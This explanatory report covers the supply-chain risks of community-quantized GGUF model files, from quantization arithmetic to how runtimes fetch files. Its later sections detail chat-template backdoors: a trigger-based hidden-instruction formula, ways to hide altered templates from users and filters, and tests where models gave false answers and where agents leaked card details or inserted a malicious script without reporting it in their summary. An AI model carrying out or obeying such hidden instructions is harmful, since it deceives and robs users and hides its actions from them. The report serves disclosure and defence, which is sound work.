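# Supply-Chain Risks of Community-Quantized GGUF Models

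## What is a GGUF file, and who makes the ones people run?

GGUF is a file format for language models that run on a person's own computer. One GGUF file contains nearly everything a program such as llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio needs to load a model and chat with it. The model is usually a compressed copy of one that an organisation such as Meta or Alibaba trained and released for anyone to download. Somebody else, often a volunteer, compresses the original, packs it as GGUF and uploads it, and most people who run models at home download that version. They are therefore trusting the uploader as well as the original developer, because the file includes anything the uploader altered, deliberately or by mistake.

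### Weights and why their size matters

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. To produce text, a program converts the conversation so far into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are grouped into large tables called tensors, with several in each layer of the model.

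The organisation that trained a model, called its model provider, normally releases each weight as a 16-bit number. These released weights are the full-precision model. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits, or 16 GB. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes up 36 billion bits, or 4.5 GB. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can easily hold the quantized model but not the full-precision one, because the operating system also needs memory.

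Smaller files also run faster, because the processor has less to read for each token. In an old table in the guide to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the standard quantization tool, a model with 7 billion weights took 127 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 55 with a simple 4-bit type. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a sample text (lower is better), rose only from 5.91 to 6.16. People gladly accept that loss, but it means a quantized model always differs a little from its original, even when everyone involved is honest.

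### Rounding four weights by hand

Four bits can hold sixteen codes, 0 to 15. To represent weights with these codes, the quantization tool stores a minimum and a step between neighbouring codes for each small block of weights, alongside the codes themselves. For example, if a block contains the weights −0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45, the minimum is −0.30 and the range is 0.75. Dividing that range into fifteen steps makes each step 0.05.

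| Weight | Steps above the minimum | Code stored | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 |

The third weight was originally 0.12 and comes back as 0.10. Any original value from 0.075 up to 0.125 would have given the same code, so nobody can recover the exact original from the quantized file. Many different originals share one quantized copy, which attackers have found a way to exploit.

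The minimum and the step also take up space. In Q4_1, one of the older GGUF types, each is a 16-bit number and a block has 32 weights, so together they add one bit per weight, for a total of 5 bits per weight.

### K-quants and the importance matrix

People now mostly download the k-quant types, which choose the step more carefully and store it in less space. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first formal description of the method outside the source code.

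The tool cuts each tensor into superblocks of 256 weights, and each superblock into blocks of 16 or 32. For every block it starts from a plain minimum and step like those in the table above. Next comes a scale search ("scale" is the usual word for the step). The tool nudges the scale slightly, works out which codes the nudged scale would give, and solves a small regression for the scale and minimum that best fit those codes. After trying a number of nudges it keeps the pair with the smallest error, for instance the weighted squared error

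$$\sum_i w_i \,\bigl(x_i - (Q_i \cdot \text{scale} + \text{min})\bigr)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an original weight, $Q_i$ its code and $w_i$ its importance. In the 2-bit type the importance is simply $x_i^2$, so that errors on large weights cost more.

For the four weights above, with equal importances and the codes 0, 7, 8 and 15, the regression gives a scale of about 0.0501 and a minimum of about −0.2957. The third weight is now reconstructed as 0.105. The other three, which had been exact, are each off by about 0.005, but the total squared error falls by a quarter, from 0.00040 to 0.00030. The drawback is that the scale now depends on every weight in the block.

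After the search, the tool quantizes the scales and minimums, then computes the final codes from the rounded values. In the 4-bit type, Q4_K, a superblock has eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers shared across the superblock convert these back to real values. The superblock therefore uses 1,024 bits for codes, 96 for scales and minimums, and 32 for the shared numbers. The total is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

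The same calculation for Q2_K gives 2.625 bits, which matches the figure in *quant descriptions*, a file in one of Hugging Face's software packages. *Llama-2-7B-GGUF*, by the volunteer known as TheBloke, lists 2.5625. The difference is exactly one 16-bit number per superblock, which was probably left out of the lower figure by mistake.

The number in each name, from Q2_K to Q6_K, is the number of bits in each code. A suffix of S, M or L (small, medium or large) indicates how much of the model gets more bits than that. Files therefore average more bits than their base type, as the figures for Llama 2 7B show. The averages come from llama.cpp's guide and the file sizes from TheBloke.

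| File type | Blocks per superblock | Bits per weight, base type | Average over the model | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 weights | 2.625 | 3.35 | 2.83 GB |
| Q3_K_M | 16 of 16 weights | 3.4375 | 3.91 | 3.30 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 8 of 32 weights | 4.5 | 4.84 | 4.08 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 8 of 32 weights | 5.5 | 5.68 | 4.78 GB |
| Q6_K | 16 of 16 weights | 6.5625 | 6.56 | 5.53 GB |

An 8-billion-weight model in Q4_K_M, the type that TheBloke recommends as balanced, thus comes nearer to 4.8 GB than to 4.5.

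The file's recipe is the list of which type each tensor gets. The tool has preset recipes, but a quantizer can write a custom one. According to the Hugging Face card for *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a quantization of a model with 2.78 trillion weights, the packager gave 8 bits to the tensor that produces the final token scores because errors there affect the scores directly and no later step averages them out. The extra bits add 0.54 GiB, or 0.06% of the total.

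An importance matrix, or imatrix, improves the guess about which weights matter. The quantizer runs the full-precision model over sample text and records how heavily the model uses each part of its tensors. The scale search uses these statistics in its importances $w_i$. If the sample text shows that the third weight in the example matters ten times as much as each of the others, the same regression brings it back as about 0.115, and the other three drift by between 0.013 and 0.017. Sagrista, in *GGUF quantization guide*, finds the benefit greatest at 3 bits and below. Quantizers choose their own sample text, so two people can correctly quantize the same model to the same type and produce different weights.

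### What the file contains, in order

The format's specification is *gguf.md*, from ggml, the math library that llama.cpp is built on. A GGUF file begins with a header containing four bytes that spell "GGUF", a version number (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.

The metadata come next, as a list of named values. One entry gives the model's architecture, which determines the computation the loading program performs. Others hold the tokenizer, the table for splitting text into numbered tokens. Further entries can record the name of the person who quantized the model and the name and address of the parent model. Whoever writes the file fills these in as plain text. All the required entries concern how to read the file, so those about its origin are optional.

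The tensor table follows the metadata. It lists each tensor's name, dimensions, quantization type and data position. Zero bytes then pad the file to the next multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different alignment. This padding lets the operating system map the file directly into memory without copying it first.

The weights fill the rest, which is nearly all of the file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) needed only the first 8 to 16 MB of each multi-gigabyte file to read its metadata. ggml's specification describes the weights as "close or identical to the data in the original model file." Under the specification, packagers should record any deviation in the metadata, but the program that opens the file can't check whether they did, because it has no copy of the original to compare.

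The metadata includes the chat template, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. A model reads a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens, so the template marks where each turn starts and ends. If a user types "Hi there!", the template adds one marker before the message to open the user's turn, one after it to close that turn, and another to open the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Each model family learned its own markers in training. The template also determines how tool descriptions, tool results and the model's reasoning appear in the text.

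A chat template is a program that runs every time someone adds a message. NobodyWho, which makes a library for running local models, explains in its May 2026 article *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* that the template language, Jinja, has loops, conditions and assignments, and that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long. Someone can replace the template without training the model or changing its weights. Debian's manual documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata, including a new chat template.

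### From the provider to the user's machine

A model reaches the user through a model provider, a quantizer, a hub and a runtime. Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient example because Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide gives the commands for most of the process.

Qwen trains the model and uploads the full-precision weights to Hugging Face, along with smaller files for the tokenizer and settings. A quantizer downloads these files and runs a conversion script, which packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single GGUF file at 16 bits. This step can change the weights, because Qwen trained the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range and coarse precision, and the script's ordinary 16-bit output divides the bits differently between range and precision. Qwen therefore advises keeping the weights in bfloat16, or sometimes converting them to 32 bits, before quantizing.

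The quantizer may then compute an imatrix from a text of their choice. Next, they run the quantization tool, `llama-quantize`, with a preset such as Q4_K_M, and this is the step where most of the information is lost. Finally, they upload the result with a card, a page that describes the files. The provider need not take part. The quantizer doesn't need a powerful machine or much skill either, since a Hugging Face service called GGUF-my-repo does the conversion from a web page, using a copy of llama.cpp that it updates every six hours.

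Some providers, such as Qwen, quantize their own models. Qwen publishes GGUF files but leaves out mixtures that turned out badly, and suggests that readers look for community-made versions. Egashira and colleagues give a practical reason outsiders usually do the work: the k-quant search needs more computation than simple rounding, so one person does it and many download the result. The 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers.

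Hugging Face is a hub, a site that stores and distributes model files, and it delivers the quantizer's file as uploaded. Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* describes a "Use this model" button that opens a GGUF model directly in LM Studio. A single typed command does the same in Ollama. Ollama's own registry packages a model as a bundle of separate layers, with its template written in Go's template language, so somebody has to rewrite the provider's Jinja template before the model gets there.

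The runtime is the program that opens the file, such as llama.cpp or an application built on it like LM Studio. It reads the metadata, maps the weights into memory and runs the chat template on the conversation. As it computes, it converts the codes back into approximate weights, and it picks tokens one at a time until it picks one that means "stop".

Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, called this "long chain of components" fragile and "developed by different parties" when explaining why local models work poorly with coding agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought it very likely that whatever a user observes is still subtly broken somewhere along the chain. He was talking about bugs, but they also matter for security, because a user who sees odd behaviour from a local model has good reason to assume an accidental fault rather than tampering.

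### How the format and its quantizers came about

Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's Llama model on ordinary hardware. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes the project's first description, which gave its main goal as running the model, quantized to 4 bits, on a MacBook. The description added that Gerganov had "hacked" the project together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

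The first file formats, GGML, GGMF and GGJT, stored the model's settings as a list of values without names, so a program could not tell which architecture a file contained, and adding a setting broke existing files. In mid-2023, a change titled *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations* added the k-quants to llama.cpp. In July, Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released Ollama, which let people download and run a model with one or two commands.

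GGUF followed on 21 August 2023. Its named metadata solved the problem of settings and could also store chat templates. Version 2, which added support for larger models, came within a week. TheBloke's Llama 2 files use that version and work with llama.cpp from 27 August onwards. Version 3 added support for computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

*Quantization improvements for k_quants* (ikawrakow, 2023) introduced a new scale search for several of the k-quants, which Gerganov approved on 22 August, the day after GGUF's introduction. The type names stayed the same, so a "Q4_K" file from July 2023 and one from that September can come from different algorithms.

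TheBloke, who took part in that discussion, was the best-known quantizer of this period. TheBloke's Llama 2 7B repository alone offers twelve files, ranging from 2 to 8 bits. A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and donations from many patrons supported the work. Others have since taken on the same role. mradermacher publishes separate versions with and without an imatrix, and still refers beginners to TheBloke's instructions. Sagrista directs readers to bartowski and the company Unsloth.

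In February 2026 ggml.ai, Gerganov's team, joined Hugging Face, the largest hub. Hugging Face now hosts GGUF files and employs the people who maintain the format, the quantization tool and the main runtime. llama.cpp reached version 1.1.0 on 26 November 2026.

Volunteers still make files that no preset would produce. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* on Hugging Face uses a patched version of an older 4-bit type to match the 4-bit weights released by the provider, Moonshot. The largest file is 544 GiB, and the packager published the recipe on the model card.

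## Why do users run third-party quantizations without checking them?

A user can download and start a quantized model with one command. Checking it against the original requires a second, much larger download, some skill with the quantization tool, and a judgement about which differences are benign. Common runtimes don't perform this check. Many providers don't publish GGUF files, so users must use a third party's copy, make their own, or go without.

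### How many files there are, and whose people download

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. That is roughly ten files per repository, because quantizers usually upload a model in several sizes. GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized distributions on the site. An older, undated Hugging Face guide gives a total of 45,000, which is probably a count of repositories. The files also run on machines exposed to the internet. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, cites an internet-wide measurement that found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama.

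Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models for LM Studio, had 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%, and Qwen had 4.6%. Three repackaging accounts (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together had over 22%. These figures show how much of the traffic goes through a few intermediaries, but they are not shares of GGUF downloads, because comfy and mlx-community mainly serve other formats and the totals include image and speech models.

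Constellation Research quoted a 2026 Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth third as a source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google. Other developers are therefore building on models that Unsloth repackaged, and could inherit any fault in them.

An attacker could upload a malicious model unnoticed among the 180,000 repositories, or steal an account with a large following and reach many machines at once.

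### Why people don't start from the original

Before anyone can convert a model with a new architecture, someone has to add support for it to llama.cpp, and the company that trained the model seldom does this. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, classified 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp up to March 2026. Across the 69 model families with at least five changes each, the median number of changes made by the model's owner was zero. Owners made 6.7% of these changes overall, compared with 34.4% by llama.cpp's core team and 30.2% by people of unknown affiliation. Many owners therefore contribute to neither the code nor the file it produces.

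Some developers publish official GGUF files, but only after a delay. Tencent released Hy3, a model with 299 billion weights, on 2 July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026) notes that official GGUF versions followed within eleven days. People want to try a model while it is news, and anyone who couldn't wait needed either someone else's GGUF file or the means to convert about 600 GB of 16-bit weights.

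Sometimes the provider itself sends users to a third party. Google's documentation for running Gemma 4 in llama.cpp gives a command that downloads the file from ggml-org, the account of llama.cpp's developers. Runtimes do something similar. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* advertises that version 0.30 runs more GGUF models, including fine-tuned ones published by Unsloth. Following such advice is sensible, but the same command works equally well with the account name of a publisher nobody has recommended.

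To check a quantized model against the original, a user has to download the original, which is over three times the size of a Q4_K_M copy. Users can compare the weights one tensor at a time, so this mostly needs disk space and bandwidth. Comparing behaviour requires running the original, and many people chose the quantized copy because they can't do that.

It is also hard to know what a correct file should look like. Even honest quantization changes every tensor it compresses, so the quantized file's hash will not match any hash the provider published. Comparing the file with another quantizer's version of the same model can mislead even a careful tester. Patodiya ran programming tests on 305 versions of models in Ollama's official library and found seven, all low-bit versions of small models, that solved almost nothing. The first write-up compared five of them with bartowski's files and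 concluded that the conversions in Ollama's library were defective. But bartowski had used an importance matrix, and whoever made the library's files had not. When Patodiya quantized the original models without one, the resulting weights exactly matched those in all five library files.

A bad file also doesn't necessarily look bad. The seven failing models load and produce text at normal speed. When asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, one of them writes a fluent introduction, a function header and a description, but no code. Patodiya also describes an earlier research project that scored 0% with one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in a 2-bit version from Ollama. The researchers blamed the low precision, but 2-bit versions of that model made with an importance matrix solve 106 to 113 of 164 tasks. It isn't certain that the project used the same file, but most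 users would explain the failure the same way, because they expect a heavily compressed model to be less capable.

### How a short name becomes a file

In Ollama 0.9.0's source code, a full model name has a host, a namespace (usually the publisher's account), a model and a tag. Ollama fills in any parts the user leaves out.

| What the user types | What Ollama looks up |
|---|---|
| `llama3.2` | `registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3.2:latest` |
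| `llama3.2:1b` | `registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3.2:1b` |
| `someone/llama3.2` | `registry.ollama.ai/someone/llama3.2:latest` |
| `hf.co/someone/Llama-3.2-GGUF` | `hf.co/someone/Llama-3.2-GGUF:latest` |

The registry returns a manifest, which lists the size and digest of each of the model's layers (Ollama, 2025). A digest is a hash that identifies the exact bytes, and Ollama stores each layer under its digest. The name the user typed is not tied to particular bytes. Comments in the 0.9.0 code describe names that end in a digest, but the structure that holds a name has no field for one. According to a note in the code, the developers removed the digest check and planned to restore it.

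If a user names a Hugging Face repository without giving a quantization type, the hub selects Q4_K_M. If the repository has no Q4_K_M file, the hub selects what Hugging Face calls "one reasonable quant type". The hub also selects a chat template from a list of common ones, based on the template in the GGUF file. An uploader can override that choice by adding a file named `template` to the repository. Two more files, `system` and `params`, set the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message) and the sampling settings. A user who inspected only the GGUF file would not see any of these three files.

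Even a name that includes a quantization type can retrieve the wrong model without warning. A user described such a case on Hugging Face's forum in August 2026, in *Site problem for ollama pull*. A repository with "V6" in its name contained two Q8_0 files, one for version 5 of the model and one for version 6. The site's ready-made command ended in `:Q8_0`, and the hub returned version 5, a 36.9 GB file, with no notice that another file matched. A second forum member compared the manifests and found that the full filename led to version 6, but could not work out what rule had selected version 5. This was an accident in an untidy repository.

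The other two runtimes are just as convenient. llama.cpp takes an account and repository name after the option `-hf`, as in Google's example. For LM Studio, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives the command `lms get`, which accepts a full address or only a search word such as "qwen". Adding `@Q6_K` to the address selects that quantization type.

The checks in Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio cover transport and format. After a download, Ollama hashes the bytes it received and compares the result with the manifest, a step it reports as "verifying sha256 digest". This catches damaged downloads. llama.cpp has to read the header and tensor table before it can run a model, so a truncated or malformed file generally fails to load. Its `--check-tensors` option looks for invalid values among the weights but is off by default. LM Studio uses llama.cpp for GGUF files, and after downloading a model,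 the user's next step is to select and load it. None of the three programs fetches the provider's original for comparison, so a tampered file that arrives intact and follows the format will pass.

### What the user takes on trust

Running the file therefore rests on several assumptions, with uneven support.

A model's label is supposed to identify its source, but the uploader writes the repository name, the model card and the parent-model metadata, so all three could be wrong together. Patodiya found that the phi3.5 file in Ollama's library was byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, and had the same tensors as a third. There is no sign of malice, but a user who checked one of these four files against another would have been comparing identical tensors.

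Users also assume that the quantization is faithful. The best support for this is that researchers have rebuilt some files from the full-precision weights and got the same tensors. They did this for nine files from Ollama's library in Patodiya's study (the five failing ones and four working versions of a smaller model) and for several files by bartowski in Liu and Tsai's. These few files all come from well-known publishers, so they are weak evidence about other repositories. A dishonest quantizer could retrain or edit the weights before quantizing them, and the result would load and chat like any other.

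Users also assume that the chat template and metadata are as the provider wrote them. They could at least check the template, which is readable text that anyone can extract and compare with the provider's. But a difference proves little on its own, since packagers and companies often have good reasons to adjust a template. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files. A missing template can also quietly ruin a model. Two of TheBloke's DeepSeek Coder files have no template, so Ollama falls back on a generic format. In Patodiya's tests, the two files solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks with the generic format, and 98 and 101 with the format the model was trained on. A malicious template can do more, including giving the model instructions the user never sees.

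A command like `ollama run hf.co/bartowski/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-GGUF` identifies the publisher only by account name. Ollama's 0.9.0 code allows only unaccented Latin letters, digits, hyphens and underscores in account names. This keeps out lookalike letters from other alphabets, but "bart0wski" with a zero is still valid. A thief with the real account's password or upload token could publish under the correct name. So could someone who registered the name after its owner gave it up, if the hub allowed it, and every old script and tutorial would then point to the new owner's files. Such references last for years, as mradermacher's to TheBloke have. Users rely on the hub's account security and the hope that the real owner would notice and complain.

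A model name that leads to a good file today may lead to a different one next month. When Patodiya downloaded the five failing Ollama files again in October 2026, they were the same as in August, but someone had republished another model in the study under the same name. Such replacements are usually repairs that users need. In 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers found that many older files lacked a setting for how to split text before turning it into tokens, and 26 of the 305 library versions still lack it. Later replacements don't affect users who keep the original download, but anyone who pulls the model again or sets up a second computer gets whatever file the name points to that day. Users can pin the exact bytes with a digest, although this doesn't verify that the original file was good.

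Many people assume that a clean result from Hugging Face's security scan covers the whole file. The hub runs several scanners, which look for known malware, code hidden in saved Python objects, and weaknesses in model formats and program files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF files with malicious chat templates, and no scanner flagged them, because none is designed to check templates for harmful instructions. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio before publishing, and neither committed to a fix. In a November talk at a conference of OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, two of the researchers argued that the hub "launders trust". They said that a copied model card, a metadata viewer and a clean scan all reassure the user, although none of them involves checking the template that runs.

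Finally, popularity can make a model seem safe. Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal safety signal, and more users do mean more chances for somebody to notice a fault. But many people download a file without reviewing it, and many downloads are made by automated software. Such software fetches old models so often that Longpre and colleagues discarded all downloads more than a year after a model's creation when estimating real use. An attacker could presumably also use automated downloads to inflate a model's count.

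### The case for trusting known quantizers

The well-known volunteers have a good record in the cases anyone has checked. For the four bartowski repositories that Liu and Tsai used in their main rebuilding trial, bartowski had published the full-precision GGUF and the importance matrix and named the llama.cpp release. Someone planning to cheat would have little reason to make rebuilding easier. Patodiya tested 22 files from popular community repositories, and 20 worked properly. The other two were TheBloke's files, which lacked templates and worked once the correct one was supplied.

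Choosing the official copy can even leave a user worse off. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in Ollama's library solved none of the 164 tasks, while bartowski's solved 104. Specialists who quantize models every day may be better at it than a registry that converts everything with the same settings.

Openness also helps, because llama.cpp's code is public and anyone can quantize a model or report a problem. After Patodiya published a mistaken first diagnosis, an outside reader reproduced one of the failures on an ordinary Debian computer and suggested that the missing importance matrix was to blame. The rebuilds then supported that explanation for four of the five failures they covered, and none of this work required permission from Ollama or the provider.

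It is reasonable for a single user to pick a familiar account and skip the check, because the chance that any one file is malicious seems small and checking it could take an evening. A registry has more reason to check, since one check protects everybody who downloads the file. Patodiya's basic test takes about 30 seconds of text generation per model on a consumer graphics card, yet none of the registries in the study documents such a test.

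Reputation also depends on people noticing harm and tracing it to the uploader. Five library files that couldn't complete simple programming tasks stayed available, unchanged, from August to October 2026. A backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase would be much harder for users to notice.

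## What can a changed chat template make a model do?

An attacker can edit the chat template in a model file's metadata to plant a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, without changing the model's weights. When the phrase appears, the edited template gives the model instructions that the user never sees. In tests, most models followed these instructions. They gave false answers and put the attacker's links in their replies, and one that was shopping on a user's behalf sent the card details to the researchers' server.

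### Why a template has so much influence

The runtime passes every conversation through the template, but the chat window shows only the user's messages and the model's replies. If the template adds a few sentences to the prompt, the user can't see them, and the model can't distinguish them from text written by the user or the app's developer.

The template also controls where the extra text goes. Developers train chat models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, so a model is more likely to follow an instruction placed there. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same hidden instruction in both positions on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it generally worked better in the system prompt.

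Companies often put a filter in front of a model to catch messages that try to manipulate it. In *The Program You Never Read*, Elliott (2026) points out that such a filter inspects the user's message before the template runs, so it misses anything the template adds, removes or rewrites. A filter on the model's replies might catch a link to a suspicious address, but it is unlikely to notice a wrong date.

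Besides adding text, a template can delete the system prompt, including any safety rules in it, or swap words in the user's request so that the model answers a different question. It can also check the date and behave normally until a chosen day. Elliott also describes a template that tells the model to end its reply with an image link whose address contains the conversation. If the app loads images automatically, it sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

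To do this, an attacker only has to swap the template in a popular GGUF file and upload the result under a plausible name. The weights are unchanged, so someone who rebuilt the quantization and compared every tensor would find a perfect match.

Fogel and colleagues write the basic attack as a formula. Let $T$ be the original template, $m$ the conversation, $u$ the user's latest message, $\tau$ the trigger phrase and $\pi$ the hidden instruction. The altered template $T'$ produces

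$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi + T(m) & \text{if } u \text{ contains } \tau\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the plus sign means placing $\pi$ at the top of the prompt as a system instruction, ahead of the real system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text it would have received from the original template.

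### The 2025 disclosure

Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, published the attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a demonstration with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. With the altered template, the model told jokes and answered general questions normally. When a user asked for a web page, the template made the model include a malicious script in the code. Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to use tools, so a user who noticed an unusual template would have had an innocent explanation for it.

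Checking the template on Hugging Face's website would not have helped much either, because the site displayed the template from the first GGUF file in a repository as if all the files had the same one. An attacker could therefore put a clean template in the first file and an altered one in the Q4_K_M version, the site's default for Ollama users. Users had to open each file's header separately to discover this. LM Studio's model search didn't show templates, and the program loaded them without requiring the user's approval.

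The demonstration covered one model and one kind of request. It did not establish whether other models would respond the same way or whether the attack depended on a particular runtime.

### Testing eighteen models

Pillar's researchers then worked with a team at Fujitsu to test eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. They tested each model under four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with a trigger phrase present or absent. The two mixed conditions rule out the possibility that the trigger phrase changed the answers by itself or that the altered template damaged the model even while dormant.

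In the main experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. The trigger was a polite request for precision, the kind real users make, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers in a confident tone. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy changed by just 1.7 percentage points on average. Individual models varied more than these averages suggest.

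| Model | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

When attacked through its chat template, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia and gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. Few readers would notice the wrong year, though many would notice the wrong capital.

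Without the trigger phrase, the model behaves harmlessly because the changed template gives it the same prompt as the original template would. The small differences in those scores are presumably measurement noise. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could use the model for months without discovering the backdoor.

Other designs are easier to notice. Wang and colleagues put their hidden instruction in every conversation and had the model look for the trigger. The instruction therefore changes every prompt, and in one test Mistral-Small's accuracy at sorting text messages dropped from 77% to 57% even when the trigger was absent. An attacker can avoid this drop in accuracy by having the template check for the trigger instead.

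In a second experiment, Fogel and colleagues tried to make the models include an attacker's web address in their replies. The trigger was an ordinary request for references. The models included the address in about 90% of cases when the instruction specified a visible link, and in 81% when it specified a link inside an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display. A third version, with the address encoded, succeeded 67% of the time, ranging from 0% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. No model produced the address in any of the other three conditions.

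The choice of runtime made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three models in llama.cpp, Ollama and two server programs, vLLM and SGLang. In all twelve combinations, accuracy under attack was below 10%. This is expected, because each runtime runs the template and passes the resulting text to the model. Ollama users who download directly from Hugging Face might sometimes avoid the attack, because the hub selects their template, but only if the attacker hasn't overridden that choice.

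Models that follow instructions well were generally easier to attack. Within the Llama family, the largest model gave almost no correct answers under attack, while the smallest still got about a fifth right. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared commercial models with open ones, and also suggested that better instruction-following was the reason. Neither study proves this, and Qwen3-4B resisted the attack well on factual questions but produced the visible link every time. The models in Fogel and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models follow instructions better, which might make them easier to exploit, although they may also detect suspicious instructions more readily.

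### When the model can act

An agent is a program that lets a model use tools such as a browser or a command line. It can do harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a false answer does harm only if somebody believes it.

Fogel and colleagues tested an altered Qwen3-14B with BrowserUse, an open-source program that operates a web browser. They asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, email, address and full card details (all invented) to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. The wording of the payment form triggered this, so the user didn't have to type anything in particular. In three runs with a task that never reached the checkout, the agent sent nothing to the server.

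The other demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. When a developer asked for an application to be made ready for release, the agent did the work but also added a script from the attacker's server to the web page. It did not mention the script in its summary of the changes. When someone opened the finished page, the script stole a login token for the developer's programming environment. Two of the researchers described another case in their November OWASP talk, where a coding agent doing an ordinary task installed a software package that the attacker controlled.

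Each of these demonstrations had only a handful of runs. For a broader test, the researchers used two public benchmarks and counted 3,868 episodes, or complete attempts at a task. AgentDojo simulates banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. Agent Security Bench measures how often an agent picks a malicious tool over a legitimate one. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

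| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without a trigger never exceeded 0.8%. On the other benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B chose the malicious tool 15.0% of the time without a trigger, but it did so about as often (17.2%) with a clean template, so this is not evidence that the backdoor activated without its trigger.

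Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before acting, was much harder to hijack. Fogel and colleagues found that in about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks, the model focused on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In 28% it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and in 15% it added extra digits to the attacker's account number. It rarely refused. The researchers therefore consider the low success rate of the attacks a side effect of how the model reasons, not evidence of better safety.

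That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The other two models received a ready-made tool call to copy and Qwen3-8B did not, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers predict that the same help would close most of the gap. The two Qwen3 models also kept the highest accuracy under attack on the factual questions, which involved no tool calls. Whenever the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded, the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction first, so a person reading it could have caught the attack.

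The benchmarks' own defences mostly failed. AgentDojo's defence marks emails, web pages and other outside material so that the model treats them as data, but the hidden instruction is in the system prompt, so the marking had no measurable effect. One of Agent Security Bench's defences cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but stopped the model from completing any legitimate tasks.

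### Can sandboxing, comparison or scanning stop it?

A sandbox limits what a template can reach on the computer that runs it. Without one, a template can run system commands, as happened with CVE-2024-34359. Some software still lacks this protection. Cyber Security News reported in 2026 that one SGLang function rendered templates without a sandbox. But a sandbox does not stop a template from adding hidden instructions, because these are only text, inserted with the same conditions and loops that legitimate templates use. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found attacks of this kind in real uploads, and they did not need to break out of a sandbox.

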